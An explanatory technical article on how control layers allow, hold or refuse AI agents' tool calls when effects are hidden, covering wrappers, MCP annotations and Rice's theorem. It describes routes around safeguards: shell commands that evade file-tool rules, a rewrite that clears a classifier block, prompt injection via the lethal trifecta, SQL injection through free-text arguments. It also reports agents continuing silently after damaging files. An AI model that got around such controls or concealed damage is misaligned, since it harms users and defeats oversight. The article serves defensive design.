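# Agent tools with hidden effects: narrowing the tool, requiring review or refusing the action

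## How a control layer decides on an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly making tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, for example to search a folder, send an email or run a command. The model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result. Because a call can delete files or send private data out of the company, developers add a control layer that decides whether each call runs, waits for review or is refused. This layer can be part of the harness or a proxy beside it.

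A control layer can easily decide whether to allow an action when the tool call shows what it will change, but often the call doesn't show this. For example, a command that runs a script includes the script's name but not what the script does. Developers can replace such a tool with narrower operations, or have the control layer hold the action for review or refuse it. These options differ in how many dangerous actions they let through, how much review they require and how much useful work they block.

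### The path of a tool call

An agent tidying a code repository might try to delete a branch (a separate line of work) called old-login. Before the model produces anything, the harness sends it the user's instruction and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model decides when and how to call them. A control layer can act at this stage by leaving a tool off the list. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, does this when a user denies a whole tool.

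The model then replies with a request containing an identifier, the tool's name and an input object, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out. Here the name is `delete_branch` and the input is `{"name": "old-login"}`. The control layer makes its decision now, before anything has happened to the repository, and the request is its main source of information.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, give a formal description of this moment. An enforcement point intercepts the call, and a decision point evaluates it as a tuple:

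(tool name, arguments, context, budget, metadata)

The context can include the working folder, the state of the repository and the agent's earlier calls. The budget sets limits such as a maximum number of calls. From these the decision point computes a risk score,

R(call) = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context),

where each r rates one source of risk and each w sets how heavily it counts. The call needs approval when R reaches a chosen threshold. The middle term is the weak one for present purposes, since a rating of the arguments can be no better than the arguments are informative. A branch name is informative. A command line may or may not be.

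Products differ in how much context they give the control layer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It leaves out the results of those calls, which Anthropic explains is to prevent hostile text in a file or web page from manipulating the classifier directly. But this also means that if the agent opened a script before asking to run it, the classifier does not receive what the agent read.

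Once the control layer allows the call, the harness runs the function with whatever access the harness itself has, and the branch disappears. The harness then returns a result under the same identifier, with an error flag if the function failed. The model reads the result and makes its next request, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The result contains only what the function reports. If the function prints only "done", the model can't tell from the result what was deleted, and the deletion has already happened.

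Some calls bypass this route because Anthropic's own servers run the tools, including web search and code execution. The developer's application usually receives the record of such a call after it has finished, so a control layer inside the application can switch the tool on or off but cannot review each call before it runs.

Instructions to the model are not a control layer. A prompt that forbids deleting branches influences what the model requests, but if the model requests a deletion anyway, the prompt does not stop the harness from running it.

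### Broad tools and hidden effects

An effect is what a call reads, changes, deletes or sends outside the model. `delete_branch(name)` is a narrow tool because it performs one kind of operation, with typed arguments that the control layer can check. The layer can compare the name with a list of protected branches and refuse a request to delete the main one. `run_shell(command)` is a broad tool because it can produce many kinds of effect, such as deleting the same branch, uploading a file or erasing a disk. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a shell tool gives the harness a command string, which has the same shape for every action, while a dedicated tool gives it typed arguments that it can intercept, hold or log.

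Developers give agents broad tools mainly because agents get more done with them. A model that can write code can combine several steps and filter the results before reading them. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 could filter its own tool outputs with code, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. A developer who removes the shell may give up gains like this, though Anthropic was reporting on its own model.

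An effect is hidden if the control layer cannot determine it before the call runs, using the call and any other information it has. Broad tools do not always hide their effects. For example, if an agent sends `git branch -D old-login` through `run_shell`, a control layer that parses shell commands can find which branch will be deleted. A call to a narrow tool can still hide an effect, as when `delete_branch("old-login")` does not show whether the branch holds work that exists nowhere else.

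Whether an effect is hidden depends on the control layer as well as the tool. A layer that can query the repository can detect unsaved work. Claude Code does something close to this. Before a command that would discard any uncommitted changes, it runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there are any. Sometimes the agent can make the effect visible by rewriting the call. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the variable VAR names. If nothing in the conversation that the classifier receives assigns the variable, the classifier blocks the command by default. Anthropic notes that the block clears when the agent repeats the command with the literal path written in.

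### Three decisions and two errors

A control layer can allow a call, hold it for review or refuse it. Vendors use different words for these choices. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has allow, prompt and forbidden. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which covers agents on its software development platform, offers Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. Sigdel and Baral add a fourth outcome, transform, in which the layer alters the call or its output, for instance by redacting a secret. The call still runs, so this is a form of allowing.

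Products differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. In Claude Code and Codex, the strictest matching rule wins. According to Docker's *Permissions*, deny rules come first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so a broad allow rule overrides a request for confirmation. An operator who copied a rule set from Claude Code to Docker could find commands running where they expected a prompt.

A review gate is the point at which the harness holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer decides on it. At GitLab's gate, the reviewer sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. A block is a refusal that the control layer makes without asking a reviewer. The agent may continue after either a rejection or a block. GitLab notes that an agent may attempt an alternative approach after a user rejects its request, and the alternative is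 a new call that needs a new decision.

The control layer can make two errors. A miss lets a dangerous action run. A false alarm stops a harmless one. The corresponding rates are:

- miss rate = dangerous actions let through ÷ all dangerous actions
- false alarm rate = harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions

A control layer's miss rate and false alarm rate have to be read together. A layer can reach a miss rate of zero by refusing every action, which makes it useless, or a false alarm rate of zero by allowing every action. The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether the layer refused the action or held it for review. A wrong refusal prevents a legitimate action, while a wrong hold takes some of a reviewer's time. Frequent wrong holds also make reviewers less attentive, which practitioners call approval fatigue.

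Harmless actions usually far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a check with a low false alarm rate can stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. For example, if an agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones, a check with a 5% false alarm rate and a 30% miss rate stops 50 harmless calls and 7 dangerous ones, and lets the other 3 dangerous calls through.

Sigdel and Baral measured both errors, missed unsafe calls and false alarms, in a small simulation. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls against simulated tools, altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, and compared five levels of strictness over 225 runs. The three loosest levels, the strictest of which could only allow or deny whole tools, stopped none of the unsafe calls. Checking arguments and limiting calls and cost reduced the miss rate to about 40%, and adding approvals and redaction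 reduced it to about 32%. The false alarm rate was only 6.7% at both of these stricter levels, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% with no enforcement to 6.7% at the strictest level. One likely reason is that a task requires a series of calls, and blocking any one of them, rightly or wrongly, can end the task.

These numbers illustrate the trade-off but should not serve as estimates for a real agent, because the experiment used no language model. More importantly, the dangerous shell commands in the benchmark were recognisable from their text, and the paper's example shell policy lists the same hazards that the benchmark injects, so the experiment tested visible effects. A control layer that missed about a third of those is unlikely to do better on hidden ones.

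### Three older principles

Computer security had rules for this kind of decision long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, and three of them recur in the design of control layers:

- **Least privilege:** every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires.
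- **Complete mediation:** the system must check every access to every object for authority.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** access should depend on explicit permission, so that anything the rules do not mention stays closed.

The second principle is hard to apply to shell commands because the control layer checks the call that starts a program, but the program then makes accesses of its own. In Claude Code, a rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but Anthropic warns that it does not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. The operating system can restrict the program's own accesses. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, updated in August 2026, the kernel enforces sandbox limits on a command and every process it starts, including Python.

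The argument for fail-safe defaults is that people are more likely to notice false alarms than misses. If a rule that grants permission contains an error, someone loses access and complains, but if a rule that forbids something contains an error, access stays open and nobody may find out. Current products follow the principle unevenly. Claude Code denies an action when a server-side check returns no verdict on it. GitLab gives the agent no tools if its governance service keeps failing, and its default settings ask before a write or a deletion. However, GitLab also states that a tool with no rule configured at any level defaults to Always Allow.

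### The account clean-up

The discussion from here on uses one example. A company's user database contains accounts that engineers created for testing. Someone tells an agent to remove the test accounts that no one has used for 90 days. The agent has a shell tool, finds a script in the repository and asks to run `python cleanup.py`.

The control layer receives the name of the shell tool and the 17-character command, which is the same whichever database the script opens and whichever rows it deletes. It does not receive the name of the database, which could be a practice copy or the one that serves customers, or the list of rows that the script deletes. The script may identify test accounts by a dedicated marker, or by looking for "test" anywhere in an email address, which would also match a customer at a company called Testa. It may count an account with no recorded login as unused, even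 if a customer opened it yesterday.

Rules that match the text of a command do not help much. Anthropic gives developers a sample check that denies any command containing `rm -rf`, which would not match this command. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` would let the script run whatever it contained. Claude Code drops such rules when it enters auto mode because they allow arbitrary code to run. Denying every `python` command would stop this script, but it would also block all the harmless ones.

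Narrowing would replace the agent's shell for this task with an operation such as `delete_test_account(account_id)`, whose code checks that the account is a test account and has been idle for 90 days. Review would hold the command until a person or an automated reviewer decided on it, with as much information about the affected accounts as the control layer could obtain. Refusal would return an error to the agent and leave every account in place, including the ones the company wanted to remove.

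## Why the effects of a call can be hidden

In the account clean-up, the command `python cleanup.py` does not show what the script contains, which database it will open or which rows it will match. Any one of these gaps is enough to hide the effect. Other calls hide their effects for other reasons, and the reason limits what a developer can do. For example, a developer can at least read a script on their own machine, but usually can't read code on another company's server.

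### Six sources of hidden effects

Some tools take a whole program as their argument. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is part of the specification of MCP, a standard that lets agents use tools on separate programs called servers. It includes an example tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query. A control layer can check the region against a list of permitted ones, but the query is a program in SQL, the usual database language. The query `DELETE FROM users WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` shows the table and the operation, but not how many rows it will delete. Code in a general-purpose language can show even less, because it can work out the name of the file to delete while it runs.

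Other commands start code that does not appear in the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a project written in Rust and also runs build scripts from its dependencies. A malicious dependency's script can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, while the approval prompt shows an ordinary build command. If the command starts a compiled binary, there may be no source code to read.

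Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents detect such effects. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as running a linter or cleaning up build files, also destroyed files. Three tasks used a single readable script, three used a Makefile (a file of build instructions) that called another script, two used longer chains, and three used compiled binaries. The projects were only 10 to 41 lines long, so an agent could have read most of them in full before running anything. Even so, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. Google's Gemini CLI failed in 9 and could not run the command in the other 2. Codex asked the user every time, but its prompt showed only the command, not the hidden effects. The agents ran on models that newer ones have since replaced, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers also designed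 the tasks to mislead, so the results do not show how often ordinary scripts have such effects. They do show that a control layer can't rely on the agent to recognize what its own command will do.

The effect can also depend on the state of the system when the call runs. Suppose `cleanup.py` takes the address of its database from a setting in the terminal. If an engineer pointed that setting at the live database this morning and forgot to change it back, a command that ran on a test database yesterday will delete real customer records today. The state can also change after the decision to run a command but before it runs. The AI assistant OpenClaw guards against some of these changes. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, an approval applies only to the exact command, working folder, environment settings and contents of the files that the command names, and OpenClaw refuses to run the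 command if any of these change. This check covers the code and the settings, but the rows in a remote database can still change.

A tool may also do something that its description omits. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, show a file-writing tool that writes the file as described but also reports the size of the content to a metrics service. For a company with secret source code, that report could be a leak. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that such gaps are common. It covers 2,214 servers, and on 775 of them (35%) at least one tool's description disagreed with its code. About three quarters of the inconsistencies concerned the tool's main function, and 24.8% were side effects that the description left out. The inconsistencies were concentrated on a fairly small group of servers, and the number of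 servers does not measure how often agents call the faulty tools.

When a tool's work happens on a remote service, the control layer has little information beyond the request. A call such as `refund_order(8812)` sends one number to a payment company, whose software may also refund the shipping, email the customer or close the account. The company can change that behaviour without changing the tool's name or inputs. Adam and colleagues point out that tool code may be proprietary and may run on someone else's machines, in which case the developer can't inspect it.

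Finally, calls that are harmless on their own can do harm together. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so publishing the project makes the key public. The researchers observed Claude 4.5 Haiku doing this. A control layer that checks each call separately would have no basis for blocking either one.

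The programmer Simon Willison calls a more general version of this problem the lethal trifecta. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send messages out. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a calendar event, and the agent follows it. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog applies this to tool servers. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so nobody can judge the risk by looking at a single tool.

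### What program analysis can and cannot decide

The control layer can read the code before it runs. This reveals the effects of many scripts, but Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method of analysis can do so for all of them.

Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no procedure can correctly decide in finite time, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has that property. A property is semantic if it depends on what the program does, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Deletes a customer's account" meets both conditions, as does "stays within its refund limit", an example from *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026).

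The proof works by showing that a perfect checker would solve a problem that Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program deletes a customer's account. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Simulate P on input x, without carrying out any of P's own actions.
2. Delete a customer's account.

Q deletes an account exactly when P halts on x, because Q reaches its second step only if P finishes. The checker's answer about Q would therefore also settle whether P halts on x. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

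Rice stated his theorem for the result a program returns. It therefore doesn't cover actions such as wiping a disk, which an agent's program can do without ever returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves the same statement for the sequence of actions a program performs. The proof carries over because a program like Q takes no action while it waits for P.

A developer therefore has to choose which errors to accept. A check is sound if it never passes a dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, a sound check that always finishes must reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it rejected only a finite number, the developer could list them as exceptions, and the check plus the list would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Adam and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when their code analysis, used alone, rejected a harmless file write because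 the path was not known until the tool ran.

It is also harder to prove that a program is safe than that it is dangerous. Someone can confirm the danger by running the program in an isolated copy of the system until it does damage. But a program that has done no damage after an hour may still do some later. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this asymmetry from programs' outputs to their observable behaviour.

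The theorem gives no error rate, however. A sound check must reject infinitely many harmless programs, but these could be programs that nobody would ever write. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program, and a careful reader can work out exactly what most ten-line scripts do. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to real computers, because their finite memory makes every question about their programs decidable in principle. This is little practical help, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

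*The Two Boundaries* (2026) states two conditions for the theorem to apply. The programs must be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, and the rule must concern a non-trivial semantic property. Exact checks become possible if a developer uses a less expressive language. For example, a restricted query language without unbounded loops can allow a checker to work out every table that a query touches. A typed operation such as `delete_test_account(account_id)` restricts the agent further, since each call names one account and the checker only has to look up whether it is a test account. The code behind the operation still has to do what its name suggests, but a developer can review that code once, before any agent uses it.

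A control can also limit what a program does without predicting it. An operating system can deny a script access to a file without determining in advance whether the script will try to open it. Computer scientists have long known that this kind of monitor can enforce many rules on ordinary programs by stopping them at the first forbidden action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists reasons this is harder for agents. For example, the monitor may misclassify an action as allowed or forbidden, and some effects outside the system are irreversible, such as emails sent before the monitor stops the program.

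Many effects are hidden mainly because the analyser lacks information, rather than because of Rice's theorem. Even a perfect analyser would need the tool's code, which is unavailable when the tool runs on a remote server, and would need to be told which database is active. The theorem is mostly useful as a reason not to wait for an analyser good enough to make a shell safe for any command.

### Filters on command text and tool names

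Many coding agents filter shell commands by comparing the text of each command with a list of patterns. In early 2026, Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six products. Claude Code had about 150, Copilot in the VS Code editor had 122 in 5,600 lines of code, Codex had 120, Gemini CLI had 75, OpenCode had 10, and Cursor had none.

Adding rules to a filter catches more of the commands that its developers thought of, but it can't fix the basic problem that a command's text and its effects don't match one to one. Many different commands can delete the same file, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. One command can also have different effects, depending on its arguments and the state of the system. A filter that sees only the text must treat `python cleanup.py` the same way whichever database is active, so if the command is harmless on the practice copy and harmful on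 the live one, the filter is wrong in one case.

A list of permitted commands is safer because it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but a permitted command can still do more than the person who permitted it expected. Zhong and colleagues found reports of attackers who used the arguments of permitted commands to write files and run their own code.

Filters on tool names have even less information. In OpenClaw, an operator can remove the `write` tool and leave `exec`, which runs shell commands. The agent can still write files through the shell, and OpenClaw warns that removing `write` does not make shell commands read-only. An operator who reads only the list of enabled tools could easily think the agent cannot write files.

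Recent changes to MCP make it easier to control calls by name. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July revision, requests over the web must now carry the method and the name in headers, so that a proxy can route and count calls without opening the message. A server can also choose to copy individual inputs into headers. In the specification's `execute_sql` example, it copies the region but not the query. A proxy that reads only the headers would therefore apply the same rules to a harmless lookup and a query that deletes every customer, because both would appear as calls to `execute_sql` in the region us-west1.

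These filters still have some use. They are fast, and they stop simple mistakes whose danger is plain from the text.

### A tool's own labels

A control layer could avoid guessing if each tool came with an accurate description of its effects. MCP has labels, called annotations, that seem to provide this. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside a closed set of systems. A client (the program on the agent's side) might then skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

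The Model Context Protocol specification, in its revision of 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, such as "read-only", as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for the protocol's C# library, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. This is because the server's author writes the annotations and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code, so a tool marked "read-only" can delete files.

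The designers disagreed about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the specification is a compromise that treats every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

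By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. If an untrusted server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user answers an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly marks a tool as read-only, the user may lose files. This suggests that a client can add safeguards based on any server's label, but should relax them only based on a trusted server's label.

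The specification leaves clients to decide which servers to trust, and the blog reports that most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust. Even honest authors make mistakes, as the inconsistencies on 775 servers suggest. An annotation also describes a tool rather than a specific call, so an honest label for a shell tool can only be "destructive", whether the agent is listing a folder or erasing a disk.

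### Public reports of file damage

Zhong and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of what happens when these controls fail. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

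The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. To label causes and consequences, they first analysed 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels for the first 100 could be compared with the manual ones. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions, but the labels still depend partly on a model's judgement.

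The researchers measured consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits. In 44% of these the agent overwrote or corrupted files, in 39% it deleted them, and in 17% it leaked secrets. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total loss and 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. Agents were poor at noticing the damage, and in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

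The study counts causes across all 290 reports, including the weaknesses. Six of them concern the controls around the agent:

| Cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid policies | 130 | Fixed rules allowed misuse, or blocked so much that users bypassed them |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user had let actions run without prompts |
| Shell use outside tool policies | 77 | Rules for the built-in file tools did not cover shell commands |
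| Filters blind to effects | 52 | The filter judged the command's text |
| Ill-fitting sandboxes | 41 | The sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it exposed |
| Uninformative prompts | 31 | The prompt showed a command and not its effects |

A report can have several causes, so the rows can't be added up. For example, the three rows on shell use, filters and sandboxes total 170, but only 147 reports involved any of them. The model often made a mistake first. In 130 reports, the agent took an action that did not match what the user wanted, and the controls then failed to stop it.

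Not all of these failures involved hidden effects. When the built-in tool refuses to read a file and the agent reads it with an ordinary shell command, the effect is clear from the command, but the control layer has failed to apply its rule. The rows on filters and prompts fit the definition of a hidden effect more closely. Together they account for 52 to 83 of the 290 reports (18% to 29%), depending on how much the two rows overlap. This range is still a rough estimate, because some of the filters missed effects that a better parser would have found.

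These figures count published reports, so they don't show what share of sessions caused harm. The study has no count of all sessions, and its count of harmful ones is incomplete because most people who lose a file don't publish a report. Claude Code may have 97 reports to Gemini's 32 because it is more dangerous, has more users, or has users who are more inclined to file issues.

The same selection affects the percentages. People are probably more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, which would make the 40% too high for all accidents. But users can't report a stolen password they never notice, so the 17% for leaks is probably too low. The study is good evidence that each kind of failure occurs and that the losses can be permanent, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to cause such a failure.

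### Four questions for the designer

A designer can test for hidden effects by asking whether the control layer can answer four questions before the call runs:

1. Which resource will the call affect?
2. What operation will it perform on that resource?
3. What is the largest extent of the change?
4. Can someone undo it?

Unless the layer can answer all four questions, the designer should treat the effect as hidden. The answers must come from trustworthy information, which excludes annotations from unknown servers and the agent's own explanation of what a script does.

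Here is how four calls fare, assuming that the layer can query the code repository and the user database but does not read scripts:

| Call | Resource | Operation | Largest extent | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_branch("old-login")` | That branch | Delete | One branch | Yes, if its work exists elsewhere |
| `delete_test_account(4127)` | Account 4127 | Delete | One account | Yes, if a backup holds the account |
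| `git push` | The repository's online copy | Upload | All unpublished work on the branch | No, once someone has copied it |
| `python cleanup.py` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The third question is about an upper limit because the layer can often establish a limit even when it can't predict the exact effect. Suppose the company runs `cleanup.py` with a database login that reaches only the practice copy, in a sandbox that blocks all other files and network connections. The layer still can't determine which rows the script will delete, but it can answer all four questions: the practice copy, any change, every row, and yes if a fresh backup exists. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the login and the sandbox restrict the script without any need to predict what it will do.

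For a call that sends data, the resource includes the data as well as its destination. In the example of the leaked key, "the project's page on GitHub" is an incomplete answer to the first question. The layer also needs to list the files in the upload, including the configuration file that an earlier call copied in. Sending data can rarely be undone, since anyone who has already read the key still has it after the published file is deleted.

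A call can also pass the test and still be a bad idea. If the agent tries to delete the live database through a tool called `drop_database`, the layer can identify the resource, the operation and the extent, and can check whether a backup exists. It can then refuse the call under an ordinary rule. If the agent instead runs `python cleanup.py` with the company's usual login, the layer can't apply such a rule because the call doesn't show what the script will do. Reading the script might reveal the operation, and checking the terminal's settings might reveal the database, but the layer would still need to count the matching rows and confirm whether a backup exists to answer the last two questions.

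## Replacing a broad tool with narrower operations

The control layer can't determine the answer to any of the four questions about `python cleanup.py`, because the agent's shell can do whatever the company's login permits. A developer can change this by replacing the shell, for this task, with an operation that can only delete idle test accounts. The code behind such an operation is a wrapper, which gives the agent a narrow tool and uses something broader, here a database login, to do the work.

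Published security advice favours narrower tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of the security non-profit's list of ten major risks in applications built on language models, advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible. If an application needs to save output to a file, a shell tool could do this but could also run any other command, so OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files. Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, likewise recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that can execute any shell command.

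### Designing the wrapper

The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the effects that the task needs.
2. Define one typed operation for each effect.
3. Keep the credential behind the wrapper, where the agent can't read it.
4. Check each argument against the allowed resources and ranges.
5. Cap how much a call can change.
6. Return only what the agent needs.
7. Remove the broad tool from the agent's reach.

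In the account clean-up, the list of effects has one entry, removing test accounts that no one has used for 90 days. The agent doesn't need to read customers' names, edit accounts or touch other tables, although the shell would let it do all three. The request didn't say whether a marker in the database or the email address identifies a test account, or whether an account that nobody has ever used counts as idle. The company has to decide both to write the list. With `cleanup.py`, the script's author made those decisions and the control layer never received them.

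The developer then defines `delete_test_accounts(inactive_days, max_count)`, which takes two whole numbers. The earlier example, `delete_test_account(account_id)`, let the agent pick each account. Here the wrapper picks them, so the agent doesn't need a list of accounts and one call can do the whole job. The control layer loses some detail in return, since it learns the rule and the maximum number but not which accounts will go. A simplified version of the code looks like this:

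```python
def delete_test_accounts(inactive_days: int, max_count: int):
    if not 90 <= inactive_days <= 3650:
        return refuse("inactive_days must be from 90 to 3650")
    if not 1 <= max_count <= 100:
        return refuse("max_count must be from 1 to 100")

    cutoff = now() - days(inactive_days)
    with customer_db.transaction():
        ids = customer_db.query("""
            SELECT id FROM accounts
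            WHERE is_test = TRUE
              AND deleted_at IS NULL
              AND created_at < :cutoff
              AND (last_login IS NULL OR last_login < :cutoff)
            LIMIT :n
            FOR UPDATE""", cutoff=cutoff, n=max_count + 1)
        if len(ids) > max_count:
            return refuse("more accounts match than max_count")
        if deleted_today() + len(ids) > 100:
            return refuse("this would exceed 100 accounts today")
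        mark_deleted(ids)
    return {"deleted": len(ids)}
```

The condition on `created_at` protects an account that someone opened yesterday and hasn't logged in to yet. `FOR UPDATE` locks the selected rows, so nobody can log in to one of these accounts between the check and the deletion.

The wrapper runs as a separate service and holds the database login, so the agent can't use the login for anything else. OWASP also recommends limiting the login itself through database permissions. In its example, a shopping assistant can read the products table but can't open other tables or change anything. The clean-up login needs to read a few columns of one table and write to one of them, `deleted_at`. PostgreSQL and some other databases can also restrict a login to certain rows, in this case those with `is_test` set. A bug in the query then can't reach an account without the marker.

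The wrapper can check the two numbers with ranges alone. The user asked for 90 days, so it refuses anything lower, while a higher number is safe because it selects fewer accounts. Text arguments need more care. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy for file tools requires a path to start with the workspace folder and bans `../`, which means "the folder above". Without that ban, `repo/../passwords.txt` would pass because it starts with `repo`, even though it leads outside the folder. A link inside the folder can still point outside it, so a careful wrapper finds the file's real location before checking whether it is in the workspace.

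The wrapper enforces the cap by looking for one account more than `max_count` and refusing to delete any if it finds that many. If it instead deleted the first 60 matches and stopped, an error that marked every customer as a test account could lead it to delete 60 customers' accounts. The drawback of refusing is that a company that really has 300 idle test accounts must get a person to raise the limit. The wrapper also keeps a daily total, because the agent could stay under the cap on each call and still work through the accounts by asking for those idle for 700 days, then 500, then 300.

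The wrapper returns a count and no email addresses, because anything it returns enters the model's context and a later call could send it elsewhere. A refusal still has to include what the agent should correct, or the agent will keep guessing.

Before the call runs, the control layer receives something like `delete_test_accounts(90, 60)`. It can now answer all four questions, provided that someone has reviewed the wrapper's code and the login's permissions:

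| Question | Answer | Checks behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which resource? | Idle test accounts in the customer database | The wrapper fixes the database address and the query's conditions, and refuses fewer than 90 days. The login reaches only rows with `is_test` set |
| Which operation? | Mark as deleted | The code makes no other change, and the login can write only to `deleted_at` |
| Largest extent? | 60 accounts in this call, 100 in a day | The wrapper checks `max_count` and the daily total |
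| Can someone undo it? | Yes, for 30 days | A separate job waits 30 days before it erases marked accounts |

The last step is to remove the shell, which the harness can do by leaving it off the list of tools it sends to the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, does this. OpenDev can pass work to helper agents, each with a list of permitted tools. The harness builds the helper's tool descriptions from that list, so the helper's model never receives a description of any other tool.

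A model is unlikely to call a tool that has been left off its list, but it still can, using a name it guessed or read on a web page. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool that can still be called needs enforcement at the time of the call. The harness should therefore also refuse calls to any tool that isn't on the list.

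An agent's list of tools can also grow. OpenDev's main agent has no filter on its tools, and its harness rebuilds the list when new tools register, for example after the harness discovers an MCP server. If a developer removed the shell from an agent like this, a new server could add another one. A fixed list of permitted tools prevents this.

### How wrappers fail

A wrapper gives little protection if it passes free text to the broad tool behind it. OWASP describes a tool that should run one specific shell command but fails to stop the agent from running others. In the clean-up, a developer might add a `filter` argument for flexibility and paste its text into the query after `is_test = TRUE AND`. Suppose the agent sends this:

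`email LIKE '%@old.example' OR created_at < '2020-01-01'`

SQL applies AND before OR, so the `is_test` condition no longer covers the part after OR. Unless the database login is restricted to test accounts, the query now also matches customers' idle accounts created before 2020. Putting parentheses around the agent's text fixes that example, but the agent can send parentheses too. If it sends `TRUE) OR (TRUE`, the query matches all idle accounts, including customers' accounts, and all test accounts, including those still in use. A typed argument such as `email_domain` avoids the problem if the wrapper passes it to the database as a value, because the database then never parses it as SQL.

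A tool with typed arguments is still broad if one of them chooses the operation. For example, a `mail` tool with an `action` argument might read, send or delete messages. The control layer can still handle such a tool, but only if its rules check the action as well as the tool's name.

Developers may also leave a shell available beside the wrapper. The agent can then still run `cleanup.py` without the wrapper's checks. Of the 290 public reports of file damage in the study, 77 involved shell commands that bypassed the rules for other tools. OWASP describes a similar case in which a team tries a plugin during development and switches to a better one, but the agent can still call the original.

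An agent can also get around the rules through a tool that isn't a shell. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, part of the documentation for an agent that helps engineers run cloud systems, lets an administrator block commands that match `az * delete *`, where `az` is the command-line program for Microsoft's cloud. The rule is written for the `bash` tool and also covers the other tools that take command strings, but it doesn't cover the tool that runs Python, and a Python script can start `az` itself. The administrator could add a pattern for Python code, but it would have all the weaknesses of a text filter. Denying the Python tool is safer if the agent doesn't need it.

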